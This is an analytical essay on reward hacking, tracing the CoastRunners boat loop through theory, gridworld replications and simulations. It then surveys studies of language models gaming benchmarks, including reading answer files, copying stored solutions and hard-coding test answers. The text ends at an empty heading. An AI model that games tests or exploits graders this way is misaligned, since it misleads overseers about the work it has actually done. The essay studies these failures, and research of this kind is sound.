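Suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, 50 points instead of −1. Going around earns 1,050 points per round, or about 10.3 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 50 points at every step, so an agent that maximizes this reward goes there and stays. Under the reward the designers intended, it earns −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

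Raising the goal reward M doesn't help if the mistaken reward stays at a twentieth of it. An agent that stays put for 21 steps earns 21/20 of M, the same as it earns from a full round, so staying put earns more whenever a round takes more than 21 steps on average. The better policy therefore depends on how long the agent has to wait before it can reach the goal again.

The theorem covers a more general mistake, in which the proxy reward mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how much more reward than average the agent can expect from that state on. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

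Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit some state that leads toward them but gives much less reward than average. A boat race has something like both, since a boat can finish only once per race but can return to a target repeatedly. In their example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely, because it was rewarded for getting close to the key and could keep collecting that reward.

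Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example. That example also never ends and has no discounting, whereas a race ends after its last lap and the boat's training probably discounted later rewards. With enough discounting, the intermediate rewards would lose some of their advantage, as they do in the middle of the lagoon model's range. Marklund and colleagues cite CoastRunners as a case in which designers rewarded intermediate targets to encourage fast laps, although OpenAI used the game's existing score.

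If finishing earned no reward, CoastRunners is also a cruder case than theirs. The score rewarded only a means to the end, rather than slightly overvaluing it, so no theorem is needed to explain why an agent would circle. The result matters more for a designer who has read about the boat and adds a large reward for finishing. Even if that reward is 20 times as large as each small one, the boat can still earn more by collecting the small ones forever.

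### What one would have to measure

Someone with a working copy of the game could settle most of this by recording a completed race and the loop, with the score and time visible. Comparing the points per second would show whether looping earned points faster than racing or only for longer. The race recording would also show whether the score jumps at the finish line, which would confirm or refute Amodei's recollection. OpenAI would have to supply the rule that ended an episode and the discount factor, because the game doesn't contain them.

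A single higher-scoring run would show that the agent's loop was not optimal. A person could play for points instead of racing, or a program could drive many circuits and record the score from each. The program should include routes that circle first and finish later, since an ordinary comparison between racing and looping leaves them out.

Proving that the loop was optimal is harder, because nobody can try every route. A researcher would need an upper limit on the score. A target worth v points that takes τ seconds to reappear can yield points at most once every τ seconds, so N targets can yield at most Nv/τ points a second in the long run. The boat's three well-timed targets yielded 3v/τ. If the course had 30 targets, that would be a tenth of the limit. The true maximum would be lower, because no boat could be at all 30 at once, and the researcher would have to measure driving times between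 targets to find out how much lower. If no circuit could pass more than three targets in the time they take to reappear, the agent had found the best loop. The turbo that Amodei mentioned complicates the measurement, because a boat that has just hit several targets drives faster and can reach others that a slow boat could not.

The result would also depend on the discount factor. OpenAI compared scores, which count every point equally, but the agent's training probably gave more weight to points that came early. The route with the highest final score might start slowly, which would make it a poor choice if points more than 15 or 20 seconds away counted for little. The researcher would therefore have to calculate the best policy for both the final score and the discounted return. If the loop was best only for the discounted return, the agent had learned its task well, and OpenAI could have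 got a higher score, and possibly a finished race, by raising the discount factor.

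## Do better learning algorithms reach the loop sooner?

Nobody appears to have published results from training newer algorithms on CoastRunners. A forecast for a stronger learner therefore has to rely on a tiny copy of the boat race, simulations in which researchers varied the agent's capability, and other games in which agents kept collecting the same points. We need to distinguish the ways a learner can be strong, because otherwise this evidence seems contradictory.

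### Foresight, exploration, network size and training time

Longer foresight can change which policy is best, as it did in the lagoon model. A far-sighted agent is therefore solving a different problem, and it may settle on a different policy instead of just finding the old one faster.

Wider exploration changes what the agent tries but not which policy is best. If nothing earns more than the loop, a boat that explores widely should find the lagoon earlier and stay there. If another route earns more, exploration could get the boat out of the loop, but random variation rarely will. Suppose a circling boat has to deviate from its routine for ten actions in a row, or two seconds of play, before it reaches anything better. If it deviates at random on a tenth of its actions, it will deviate ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts. By comparison, OpenAI's starter agent needed only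 about 3.5 million actions to master Neon Race.

A larger network can respond to finer details, such as how long ago each target disappeared. This should make the boat's loop tighter, and it may allow exploits that a small network can't carry out. But it gives the agent no experience of the rest of the course. Longer training mostly refines what the agent already does, especially towards the end, because many methods reduce exploration as training goes on.

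"Sooner" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a stronger learner starts looping after fewer actions, or that looping appears only once a learner is strong enough to manage it. Most of the experiments address the second meaning.

### The gridworld boat race is a tie

Leike and colleagues built the closest thing to a rerun, a small copy of CoastRunners. Its track is a ring of eight tiles. Four of the tiles have arrows, and the boat earns 3 points each time it enters one of them clockwise. It loses 1 point every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

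They trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is closely related to A3C, the method in OpenAI's starter agent, and learns only from experience gathered with its current policy. Rainbow estimates the return of each action in each situation and can also learn from older experience, in this case its latest 10,000 stored steps. Each agent had a small network with two layers of 100 units and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and reduced them to 1 in 100 over the first 900,000 steps.

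Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times with different random seeds, for 1 million steps (10,000 episodes) per run. They dropped each agent's five worst runs, mainly because A2C's exploration sometimes collapsed, and averaged the other 15. Both agents earned a high reward, and both learned to step back and forth over an arrow tile instead of driving laps.

Dithering and lapping earn the same reward at every step in this game, so higher reward does not explain the dithering. A dithering boat gains 3 − 1 = 2 points when it steps onto the arrow and loses 1 when it steps back. A lapping boat alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so it also gains 2 and loses 1 in turn, for a total of 4 points per eight-step lap. The tie therefore holds for any discount factor and any episode length, and looking further ahead would not give an agent a reason to prefer either policy.

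Something other than reward must have made the agents dither. They probably did it because dithering is easier to learn than driving a lap. The boat needs the right move on two tiles to dither and on eight tiles to drive a lap. An agent that picks randomly among the four moves has a 1 in 16 chance of making two right moves in a row and a 1 in 65,536 chance of making eight.

The agent can also learn a lap piece by piece, but early on, going back looks better to it than going on. Suppose it has just learned to step from the first corner onto the first arrow. Stepping back returns it to a corner where it knows how to earn points, while going on takes it to a corner where it has learned nothing yet. An agent that has mastered the whole track would value the two choices equally.

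This supports the habit explanation, at least when rewards are equal. Dropping the worst runs probably didn't change the result much, because an agent that drove laps would have earned as much as one that dithered, and so would have been no more likely to be dropped. Dropping those runs could still have hidden agents that got stuck on a poor policy.

Newer learners behave the same way. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* says, without giving data, that an agent trained on the proxy reward with PPO, a widely used successor to A3C, "discovers the exploit by itself". In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the race, and all of them dithered. The two largest earned about 22 points in 50 steps, while a model that drove laps without any training on the game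 earned 24.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* does report results for ten PPO agents trained on the true return, all of which drove laps. The researchers then altered each agent's network in small steps, keeping the proxy return roughly constant while making the agent's behavior as different as possible from the original. Three of the ten ended up dithering, with no net progress around the track.

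So an agent can go from racing to looping through small changes without losing much proxy reward. Ordinary training would not deliberately push it toward looping, as the researchers did, but the loss in score would be too small to discourage the shift. In CoastRunners, the loop outscored a normal race, so a racing boat that drifted toward the lagoon would have gained points.

### When a bigger network finds a better exploit

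In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when an exploit earns more than the intended behavior, which the gridworld can't show. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

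The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

In one of the sudden cases, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

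A calculation with invented numbers shows how stopping can raise the proxy reward, which is average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows from 30 to 28 meters per second, the average speed is 28. If the ramp car stops instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, but that car never reaches its destination.

This fits the forecast by Krakovna and colleagues that a poorer algorithm may behave better because it misses the exploit. It is also a reason not to trust tests on weak agents, since someone who tested only the small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no warning of what a larger one would do. OpenAI's agent could already time the targets in the lagoon, so if CoastRunners had such a threshold, that agent had passed it.

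Pan and colleagues also checked whether the faulty rewards were obviously bad. For most of them, the proxy and true rewards rose and fell together across episodes, even after training, although less closely than at the start. Only the speed reward at the merge correlated negatively with the true reward. A designer who saw the two rewards moving together in early episodes would have had little reason to worry. OpenAI similarly assumed that a high score would go with a good race.

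The five failures are not equally serious, and two are less clear failures than a boat that never finishes a race. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward counted the cost of insulin and hospital visits, so by that measure the treatment got worse, though many patients would disagree. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a problem. Both agents did what their proxies rewarded and neglected something else.

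The experiments that varied something other than network size need more careful interpretation. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent set its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Giving the pandemic agent better data on infections had a similar but weaker effect. Neither change clearly raised the proxy reward, so neither made the agent a stronger learner. Like the gridworld boat, these agents could change their behavior without changing their proxy reward.

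Training time had a separate effect in Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane along a river. One proxy rewarded staying alive but gave too little weight to flying smoothly. The true reward rose at first along with the proxy, then fell as training continued. This proxy is not among the five failures, which came mainly from comparing network sizes. A faulty reward that is harmless with a larger network can therefore still do harm over a longer training run, at least within the ranges in these experiments.

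Riverraid also provides the best example of greater capability doing no harm. Another proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew more skillfully, which raised both rewards. They shot less often, which loses points in the ordinary game, but they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

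Even here, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of a level while the game kept running. The stopped plane could not hit anything, so the agents collected the survival reward. This is the closest parallel to the boat in these experiments, since the agents earned reward by staying in one place. Pan and colleagues did not link the bug to network size, so this result is weak evidence about whether a stronger agent would find the bug sooner.

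The experiments used one learning algorithm in each simulation, with PPO in two of them, and mostly compared small and large networks, so they provide little evidence on whether a newer algorithm would find an exploit sooner than an older one. They do show that more capability can lead an agent to find an exploit and keep using it when the exploit earns more reward.

### Loops that a stronger learner should leave

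Some loops earn less reward than another policy would. According to Pan and colleagues, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) found agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeated a sub-optimal route for a small reward. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking. But if another route would have scored more, the agents were also failing to maximize the reward they were trained on. They were at a local optimum that a stronger learner should escape.

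Researchers often clip rewards when they train agents on Atari games, so that a gain of any size counts as 1 point. Ten small prizes are then worth more to the agent than one big prize, so a loop could be the best policy for the clipped reward even if it is sub-optimal for the game score. In that case, better exploration would not end the loop, but training on the real score might.

Other agents' scores on these games hint at whether the loops disappeared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) lists Kangaroo scores of about 6,200 for the IMPALA algorithm, 9,700 for DQN (the 2015 method that Rainbow builds on), 13,500 for PPO, and 14,300 for a newer variant of DQN. *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent designed to beat the human benchmark across Atari games, lists four average Kangaroo scores, from about 14,500 to 37,400.

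The differences are large, but an agent's route can't be determined from its score. An agent can raise its score by abandoning a loop, by running the loop faster, or by surviving longer in it. One of the four results in *Agent57* is 14,493 points with a spread of 5. An agent that scores almost the same every time is probably following a fixed routine, but that could be a loop that the time limit cuts off or a well-practiced path through the game. Another result is 24,034 points with a spread of more than 12,500, which suggests that the agent found a source of points in some attempts that it missed in others.

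Newer algorithms are not always stronger, either. IMPALA came out three years after DQN but scored lower on both Kangaroo and Bank Heist in the 2025 comparison. On Bank Heist, it scored 388, while four other algorithms scored between about 1,060 and 1,320. A forecast about the boat should therefore depend on how much reward a learner can earn rather than how new it is.

Bank Heist also provides some evidence of narrow habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested the trained agents on an altered version with two police cars, and all five algorithms scored zero. Unless the altered game is much harder, the agents had learned routines that worked only in the exact game they had trained on. Testing agents on a slightly changed game helps show whether a high score comes from a flexible skill or a fixed routine.

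Researchers could check for loops more directly by replaying recordings of the agents on Kangaroo and measuring what share of their points came from repeating the same short sequence of moves. If that share fell as scores rose, stronger learners would have left the loops, but if it stayed high, they would only have become better at looping.

### Wider search can find new places to stop

A learner that escapes one loop won't necessarily do what its designers want. In the NetHack competition, the agents that scored high while staying on the early levels had learned to earn the proxy reward. Dharna and colleagues explain that agents almost never reached the final victory, so rewarding it alone would have given them nothing to learn from. The score rewarded killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

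Staying near the surface may not have earned the most points, since going deeper was also rewarded. Deeper levels are more dangerous, and an agent that dies early earns nothing more, but a player strong enough to survive there might have scored more by descending, which would also have brought it closer to the real goal. NetHack is therefore a plausible case of a moderately good agent entering a loop that a very good one would leave, though there is no evidence from the competition that any agent left it.

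Exploration can create a loop as well as end one. Dharna and colleagues report Whidden's account of training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a major reward. To encourage exploration, Whidden's program stored shrunken copies of past screens and gave the agent a bonus whenever the current screen was different enough from all of them.

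At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Outside, it stopped in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and characters walking around. This movement kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent earned more by staying there than by walking to the next town. Whidden then required screens to differ more before they counted as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

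Whidden's bonus changed the reward, so this agent was not simply a stronger learner on the same reward. In CoastRunners, a similar bonus could have led the boat to leave the lagoon once its surroundings became familiar. It could also have given the boat another reward for staying, if the waves, fires and collisions kept producing new screens. Testing exploration alone would require making the boat visit more of the course without rewarding it for doing so.

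Searching for variety can uncover exploits that designers think are impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and colleagues that searched for many ways for a simulated two-legged robot to walk, varying the share of time each foot touched the ground. After the researchers removed the rule that ended an attempt when the robot fell, the search found a way to move with almost no foot contact, which had seemed impossible. The robot dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips.

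Longer training can have a similar effect when opponents keep improving. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, also described by Dharna and colleagues, the playing area at first had no edge. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders built forts, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Eventually the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which the simulator allowed by mistake, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall so nobody could use them.

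Each discovery made the other team's old strategy less successful, which pushed that team to find a new one. The CoastRunners agent had no such pressure, as far as anyone knows, since the other boats did not learn from it. It could keep circling in the lagoon for a steady reward without an opponent learning to reduce that reward. Hide-and-seek is therefore good evidence that agents can find several exploits in turn, but poor evidence that more training alone would have led the boat to a new strategy.

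### The reward decides the direction

The experiments suggest that a stronger learner is more likely to reach a loop and stay there if the loop earns more reward than the other policies it can find. It is more likely to leave if another policy earns more and the learner explores enough to discover this. When two policies earn the same reward, the learner tends to settle on the one that is easier to learn.

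The traffic simulation is good evidence that a more capable agent can move to an exploit because the exploit earns more. The gridworld is good evidence about ties, although the claim about ease of learning is an inference from how the agents learn. The weakest evidence is for the part of the rule that says stronger learners leave poor loops, because an agent could raise its Atari score either by leaving a loop or by improving it.

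None of these experiments compared how many actions different algorithms took before they began to loop, so it remains a prediction that better algorithms would loop after less training. The prediction is reasonable for CoastRunners, because a learner that finds high-scoring behavior quickly should also find a high-scoring loop quickly. But a learner that explores widely might spend longer trying the rest of the course before it settles in the lagoon, and so start looping later but end with a higher score.

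If Amodei was right that only targets earned points, the scoring rule gives no reason to expect a stronger learner to stop looping, though it might find a higher-scoring loop.

### A rerun that would settle it

The easiest test would use two versions of the gridworld, breaking the tie in favor of laps in one and dithering in the other. In the first, adding 1 point for every completed lap would make a lap worth 5 points, while eight steps of dithering would still earn 4. An agent that kept dithering would be stuck at a local optimum. In the second, one arrow tile could pay 4 points instead of 3. Eight steps of dithering on that tile would earn 8 points and a lap would earn 5, so a stronger learner should dither sooner and in more of its runs.

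For the full test, researchers would have to run the old Flash game in an emulator or rebuild it closely enough to keep the layout, the scoring and the time that targets take to reappear. Before training starts, they should set one rule for when an episode ends, since longer episodes favor the loop. They should also search for the highest-scoring route, both by hand and by program, to tell whether an agent loops because looping scores well or only out of habit.

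The baseline would be OpenAI's starter agent with its default settings, the closest available substitute for the original. Each comparison would change one thing and keep the reward the same.

| Change from the baseline | If the lagoon loop scores the most | If another route scores more |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.999 | More runs loop in the lagoon | More runs leave, if they have tried the other route |
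| Episodes that start all over the course | Runs find the lagoon after fewer actions | Fewer runs end in the lagoon |
| Network ten times as large | Boats time the targets better | Little change without more exploration |
| Ten times as much training | Boats time the targets better | Boats already in the lagoon mostly stay |
| PPO or Rainbow | The higher-scoring algorithm loops in more runs | The result depends on how each one explores |

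With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward would lose half its value after a delay of more than two minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the baseline. To vary the starting point, a script could drive the boat for a random time before handing control to the agent. The agent would then see the whole course without earning a bonus for exploring it.

Researchers should run each version with at least 20 different seeds and report every run. If all 20 runs loop, we can be 95 percent confident that at least about 86 percent of such runs would loop. OpenAI described only one looping run, which supports a lower bound of just 5 percent at the same confidence, and even that assumes nobody picked the run because it looked interesting.

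The table contains six new versions, because PPO and Rainbow would need separate runs. With the baseline, there would be 140 runs in total. If each run needed the 192 hours of play that the starter agent had on Neon Race, and each run of the long version needed ten times as much, the total would be about seven years of play. If all the runs took place at once, each using 16 copies of the game, the experiment would take five days in real time.

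The researchers should pause training every 100,000 actions and let the agent play several episodes without learning. For each episode they would record the score, the progress along the course, whether the boat finished, and the share of points from targets it had already hit on the same lap. A run would count as looping when that share stayed above half for five checks in a row and the boat made almost no progress. The number of actions before the first of those five checks would measure how soon the looping began.

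Researchers need to measure score and looping separately, because an agent can loop without scoring well. A weak agent might circle the lagoon and miss most of the targets, while a strong one races and outscores it. Time spent in the lagoon doesn't show how well an agent loops, and a higher score could come from a better loop rather than better racing.

Finally, the researchers should take the baseline agents that had learned to loop and keep training them from starting points all over the course. If those boats left the lagoon and scored more, limited exploration had kept them there. If they saw the rest of the course, returned to the lagoon and still scored more than they could on any other known route, the habit explanation would be much weaker. If the stronger learners consistently gave up a higher-scoring loop to finish the race, the conditional rule would be wrong.

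## Would an agent that understood racing still loop?

The 2016 agent could not have preferred racing, because it had no concept of a race. A current language model has learned much about racing from text and can explain why circling in a lagoon doesn't win a race. Whether it would stay on the course depends on what people ask it to do and which behavior they reward.

If someone asks the model to win the race, understanding racing should help, because the model can tell that the points are secondary and steer for the finish. If they ask for the highest score, circling is a reasonable way to do as they ask, and the model has to guess whether they would rather see a good race. If a developer then trains the model further on the score, it may end up circling even if it started out racing.

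### Language models on the small boat race

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on CoastRunners itself. Two groups have used Leike and colleagues' gridworld copy, in which moving back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much as driving laps.

Çağatan and Zhao, who trained small language models on this game, also tested four larger ones without training them on it. Each model received a text drawing of the grid, the four possible moves and its own last four steps. The prompt described neither the goal nor the reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before each move, worked out the circuit and drove laps. It averaged 48 out of a maximum of about 50 on the hidden measure of progress around the track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13. In one episode it spent the last 14 of its 50 steps moving between two tiles, although it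 wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behavior an exploit, but given its score, it looks more like confusion. GPT-5-mini earned about 9 points of visible reward, while the model that drove laps earned 24, and rocking over one tile for the whole episode would have earned about 25. GPT-5-mini was doing badly at both racing and scoring, and nobody had described the game's reward to it.

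Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version that doesn't reason at length, did much better when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 and its visible reward from −20 to 7. It still made less than half as much progress as the Thinking version did without being told the goal. Its visible reward also stayed low, so the remaining gap probably came from a lack of skill at steering through a text grid.

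The prompt in Gallego (2026), *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, listed the points for arrow tiles and the penalty for each step, and asked for as much reward as possible in 20 steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both drove laps, for a median of 10 points. Moving back and forth over one tile would also have earned 10. The agents that Leike and colleagues trained from scratch had dithered when the two options tied, so prior knowledge may have led these models to drive laps. The prompt may have helped too, because it also included an instruction to navigate to the target efficiently.

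Gallego then had the models review their attempts and rewards after every three episodes and rewrite their own instructions. After three rounds, Claude's median run went the wrong way around the track and earned −5 points. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the change lowered the visible reward as well, so a misunderstanding of the game is a better explanation. The experiment used only three random seeds.

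Neither test covers the most important case, where looping scores more than racing normally, as it did in CoastRunners. In the altered gridworld, one arrow tile gives 4 points, so moving back and forth scores more than completing laps. Researchers could test this case there by asking one group of models to complete laps and another to score points.

### Asking for the highest score

The evidence on models that can gain by exploiting a score comes mostly from programming and puzzles. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents tables of data and asked them to build predictors that scored as well as possible on a public test set. Each task contained a planted shortcut. In one, many rows came from the same source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appeared in both the training and test data. An agent could look up a source's past results instead of learning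 the general pattern. The lookup raised the public score but didn't work on new sources.

When prompted only to get a good score, the agents took a shortcut in 60 percent of runs. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate to 54 percent. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62 to 38 percent. Four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

Prasad and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the agents recognized what they were doing. Six of the seven showed awareness in at least 88 percent of their hacked runs. Awareness included naming the shortcut or questioning the method, so an agent could show it without knowing that nobody wanted the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. That mistake is understandable when the prompt only asks for a high score, but harder to excuse in the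 runs where the prompt ruled out shortcuts.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) offers more direct evidence of a model using an exploit it can recognize as unwanted. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. Ignorance of what users wanted therefore can't fully explain the behavior, though a model's later answers don't show how much users' wishes affected its choices during the task.

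Clear instructions still help. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models puzzles such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The models also had access to files, including one with the answer and one that exposed a bug in the game. Hacking was most common when the prompt gave only the rules of the game. It fell when the prompt told the models to obey the rules, and fell again when the prompt explicitly banned hacking, but it never reached zero. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also found that telling models not to use an exploit substantially reduced how often they used it but did not stop them entirely.

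Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. Once a model had read the answer file, it nearly always did so again. The models were not trained between games, so the record of earlier play was probably enough to sustain the behavior. A language model that wandered into the lagoon might keep circling for the same reason, even before anyone trained it on the score.

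### Training on the score

A short calculation shows how training can override understanding. Developers often add a penalty that discourages a language model from drifting too far from its starting behavior. If the model can only race or loop, the policy that best balances the score against a standard penalty of this kind satisfies

odds of looping after training = odds before × exp(D / β)

Here D is how much more looping scores than racing, and β is the strength of the penalty. The model's understanding of racing affects only the odds before training. Suppose the model loops once for every 1,000 races before training, and D is 1. If β is 0.5, the best policy loops less than 1 percent of the time. At 0.2 it loops 13 percent of the time, and at 0.1 about 96 percent. Without a penalty, the best policy always loops.

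The formula gives the best policy, but training may not reach it, because the model has to try looping before training can reinforce it. If the model loops in one attempt in a million, 10,000 training attempts have only a 1 percent chance of including a loop. If it loops in one attempt in a thousand, they will include about ten. A model that understands racing might therefore keep racing because it never tries looping in the lagoon and so is never rewarded for it. Better exploration would make it more likely to try.

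When racing and looping score the same, D is zero and the odds don't change. A model that drives laps in the original gridworld should therefore keep driving them during training. The small models that Çağatan and Zhao trained all learned to dither, but they had played badly before training, with visible rewards between about −24 and −36, so they had little skill at driving laps to lose. Training the Qwen model that already drove laps would have been a better test.

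Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after reasoning training, on eight kinds of task with a loophole. Reasoning training mostly means reinforcement learning on math and programming problems with answers that a program can check. In one task, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty and the grader checked only the format of the answers. A model gamed this task if it invented the missing summary.

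The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. It roughly quadrupled on average on programming tasks and rose by 43 percent on other tasks. Some of the increase may reflect ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a similar comparison from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9 percent.

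Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested at different reasoning settings gamed tasks more, on average, with high reasoning effort than with low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The opposite might be expected if models gamed tasks on impulse, since more time to reason could let them reconsider. Every model did have at least one task on which more reasoning reduced gaming. Longer reasoning can help a model keep track of what the user wants, but it can also help the model find the loophole.

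Teaching a model good values beforehand may not protect it either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on training gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. The model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on a separate set of tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Versions first given character training based on a written constitution also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of each training step made no difference on these tasks. But on text tasks unlike the programming ones, the versions with character training hacked about half as often as the ordinary model.

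An instruction may not stop a model that has already learned to hack in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which hacking learned through reinforcement learning persisted under prompts that explicitly prohibited it. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning hacked between 42 and 55 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's original persona cut hacking to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt tested and kept the gains in accuracy. This penalty belongs to the same family as the one in the formula. It worked by changing what training optimized, so it doesn't show that the model's understanding would have been enough to prevent hacking.

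*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a case in which learned hacking mostly did not carry over to a different prompt. Two small models learned to tamper with the test for an arithmetic puzzle while their training prompt included a sentence hinting at the loophole. They hacked in nearly every attempt, but the hacking almost disappeared when the researchers removed that sentence after training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest why the results differ. They trained models under 15 prompts and found that habits tended to spread more to other prompts when they were learned under a prompt close to the model's default persona than under an unusual one. A model that learned to circle under an unusual prompt about collecting points might therefore still race when asked to, but asking might not be enough if it learned to circle under an ordinary assistant prompt.

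### Why studies of stronger models disagree

Studies disagree on whether stronger models reward hack more or less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the rate on the hidden ones. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two rates, but none had a gap of zero.

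This measure can't separate cheating from poor engineering. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly cheating. But an agent will also have a gap if it honestly builds features that fail when combined. Stronger models write better software, so their gaps could shrink even if they were just as willing to cheat.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting a violation only if the record showed a deliberate exploit that affected the grade. The study examined 3,810 successful attempts at existing test tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, it compared models on tasks that all of them had passed. The share with a violation rose from 24 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for its later Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose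 from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

The rate fell in the next releases, to 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the drop came from less use of one exploit, in which an agent searched a project's stored history for the correct solution and copied it. Luo and colleagues don't credit the drop to better alignment, because the rates depend on the exploits each task offered and the study did not equalize access to the project history or the internet. The newer models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of Anthropic's drop, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

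The opportunity to hack can matter more than the choice of model. Luo and colleagues cite METR's results for OpenAI's o3, which hacked in 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another. They suggest this may be partly because the model could see the scoring function in the first set. Hacking will rise with capability if only a strong model can find or carry out an exploit, but if every model can use it, a strong model may hack less because it can succeed without it.

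Roth and colleagues also made their puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. *Breaking Bad* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It identifies a pattern of activity inside a model that strengthens as attempts fail, and reports that artificially changing this pattern affects how much the model hacks. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model fails less often and so should hack less. But people also give stronger models harder work, which could cancel the improvement.

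Across all of Roth and colleagues' games, a model's skill was a poor predictor of how often it hacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of games without hacking, 58 percent, and Google's Gemma 4 31B won the smallest, 40 percent. Yet they hacked at almost the same rate, in 9.5 and 9.0 percent of sessions. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring an effect of scale by comparing different models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ.

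Comparing models of different sizes under the same training avoids some of these problems. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for models that work with both images and text, and found less hacking in larger ones, especially with a better reward. With the better reward and clean data, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked in 11.9 percent of cases. Pan and colleagues' simulated agents had often been worse when larger, so a general rule about scale is less likely.

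The tasks are another weakness in the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence for reward hacking only "weakly plausible", because rates were low and nobody had confirmed the behavior under natural conditions. Their review covered systems up to mid-2025, and several later studies report much higher rates. But many of those studies still rely on planted shortcuts or impossible tasks, which show what a model will do when an exploit is available but not how often it will encounter one.

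### A language model at the wheel

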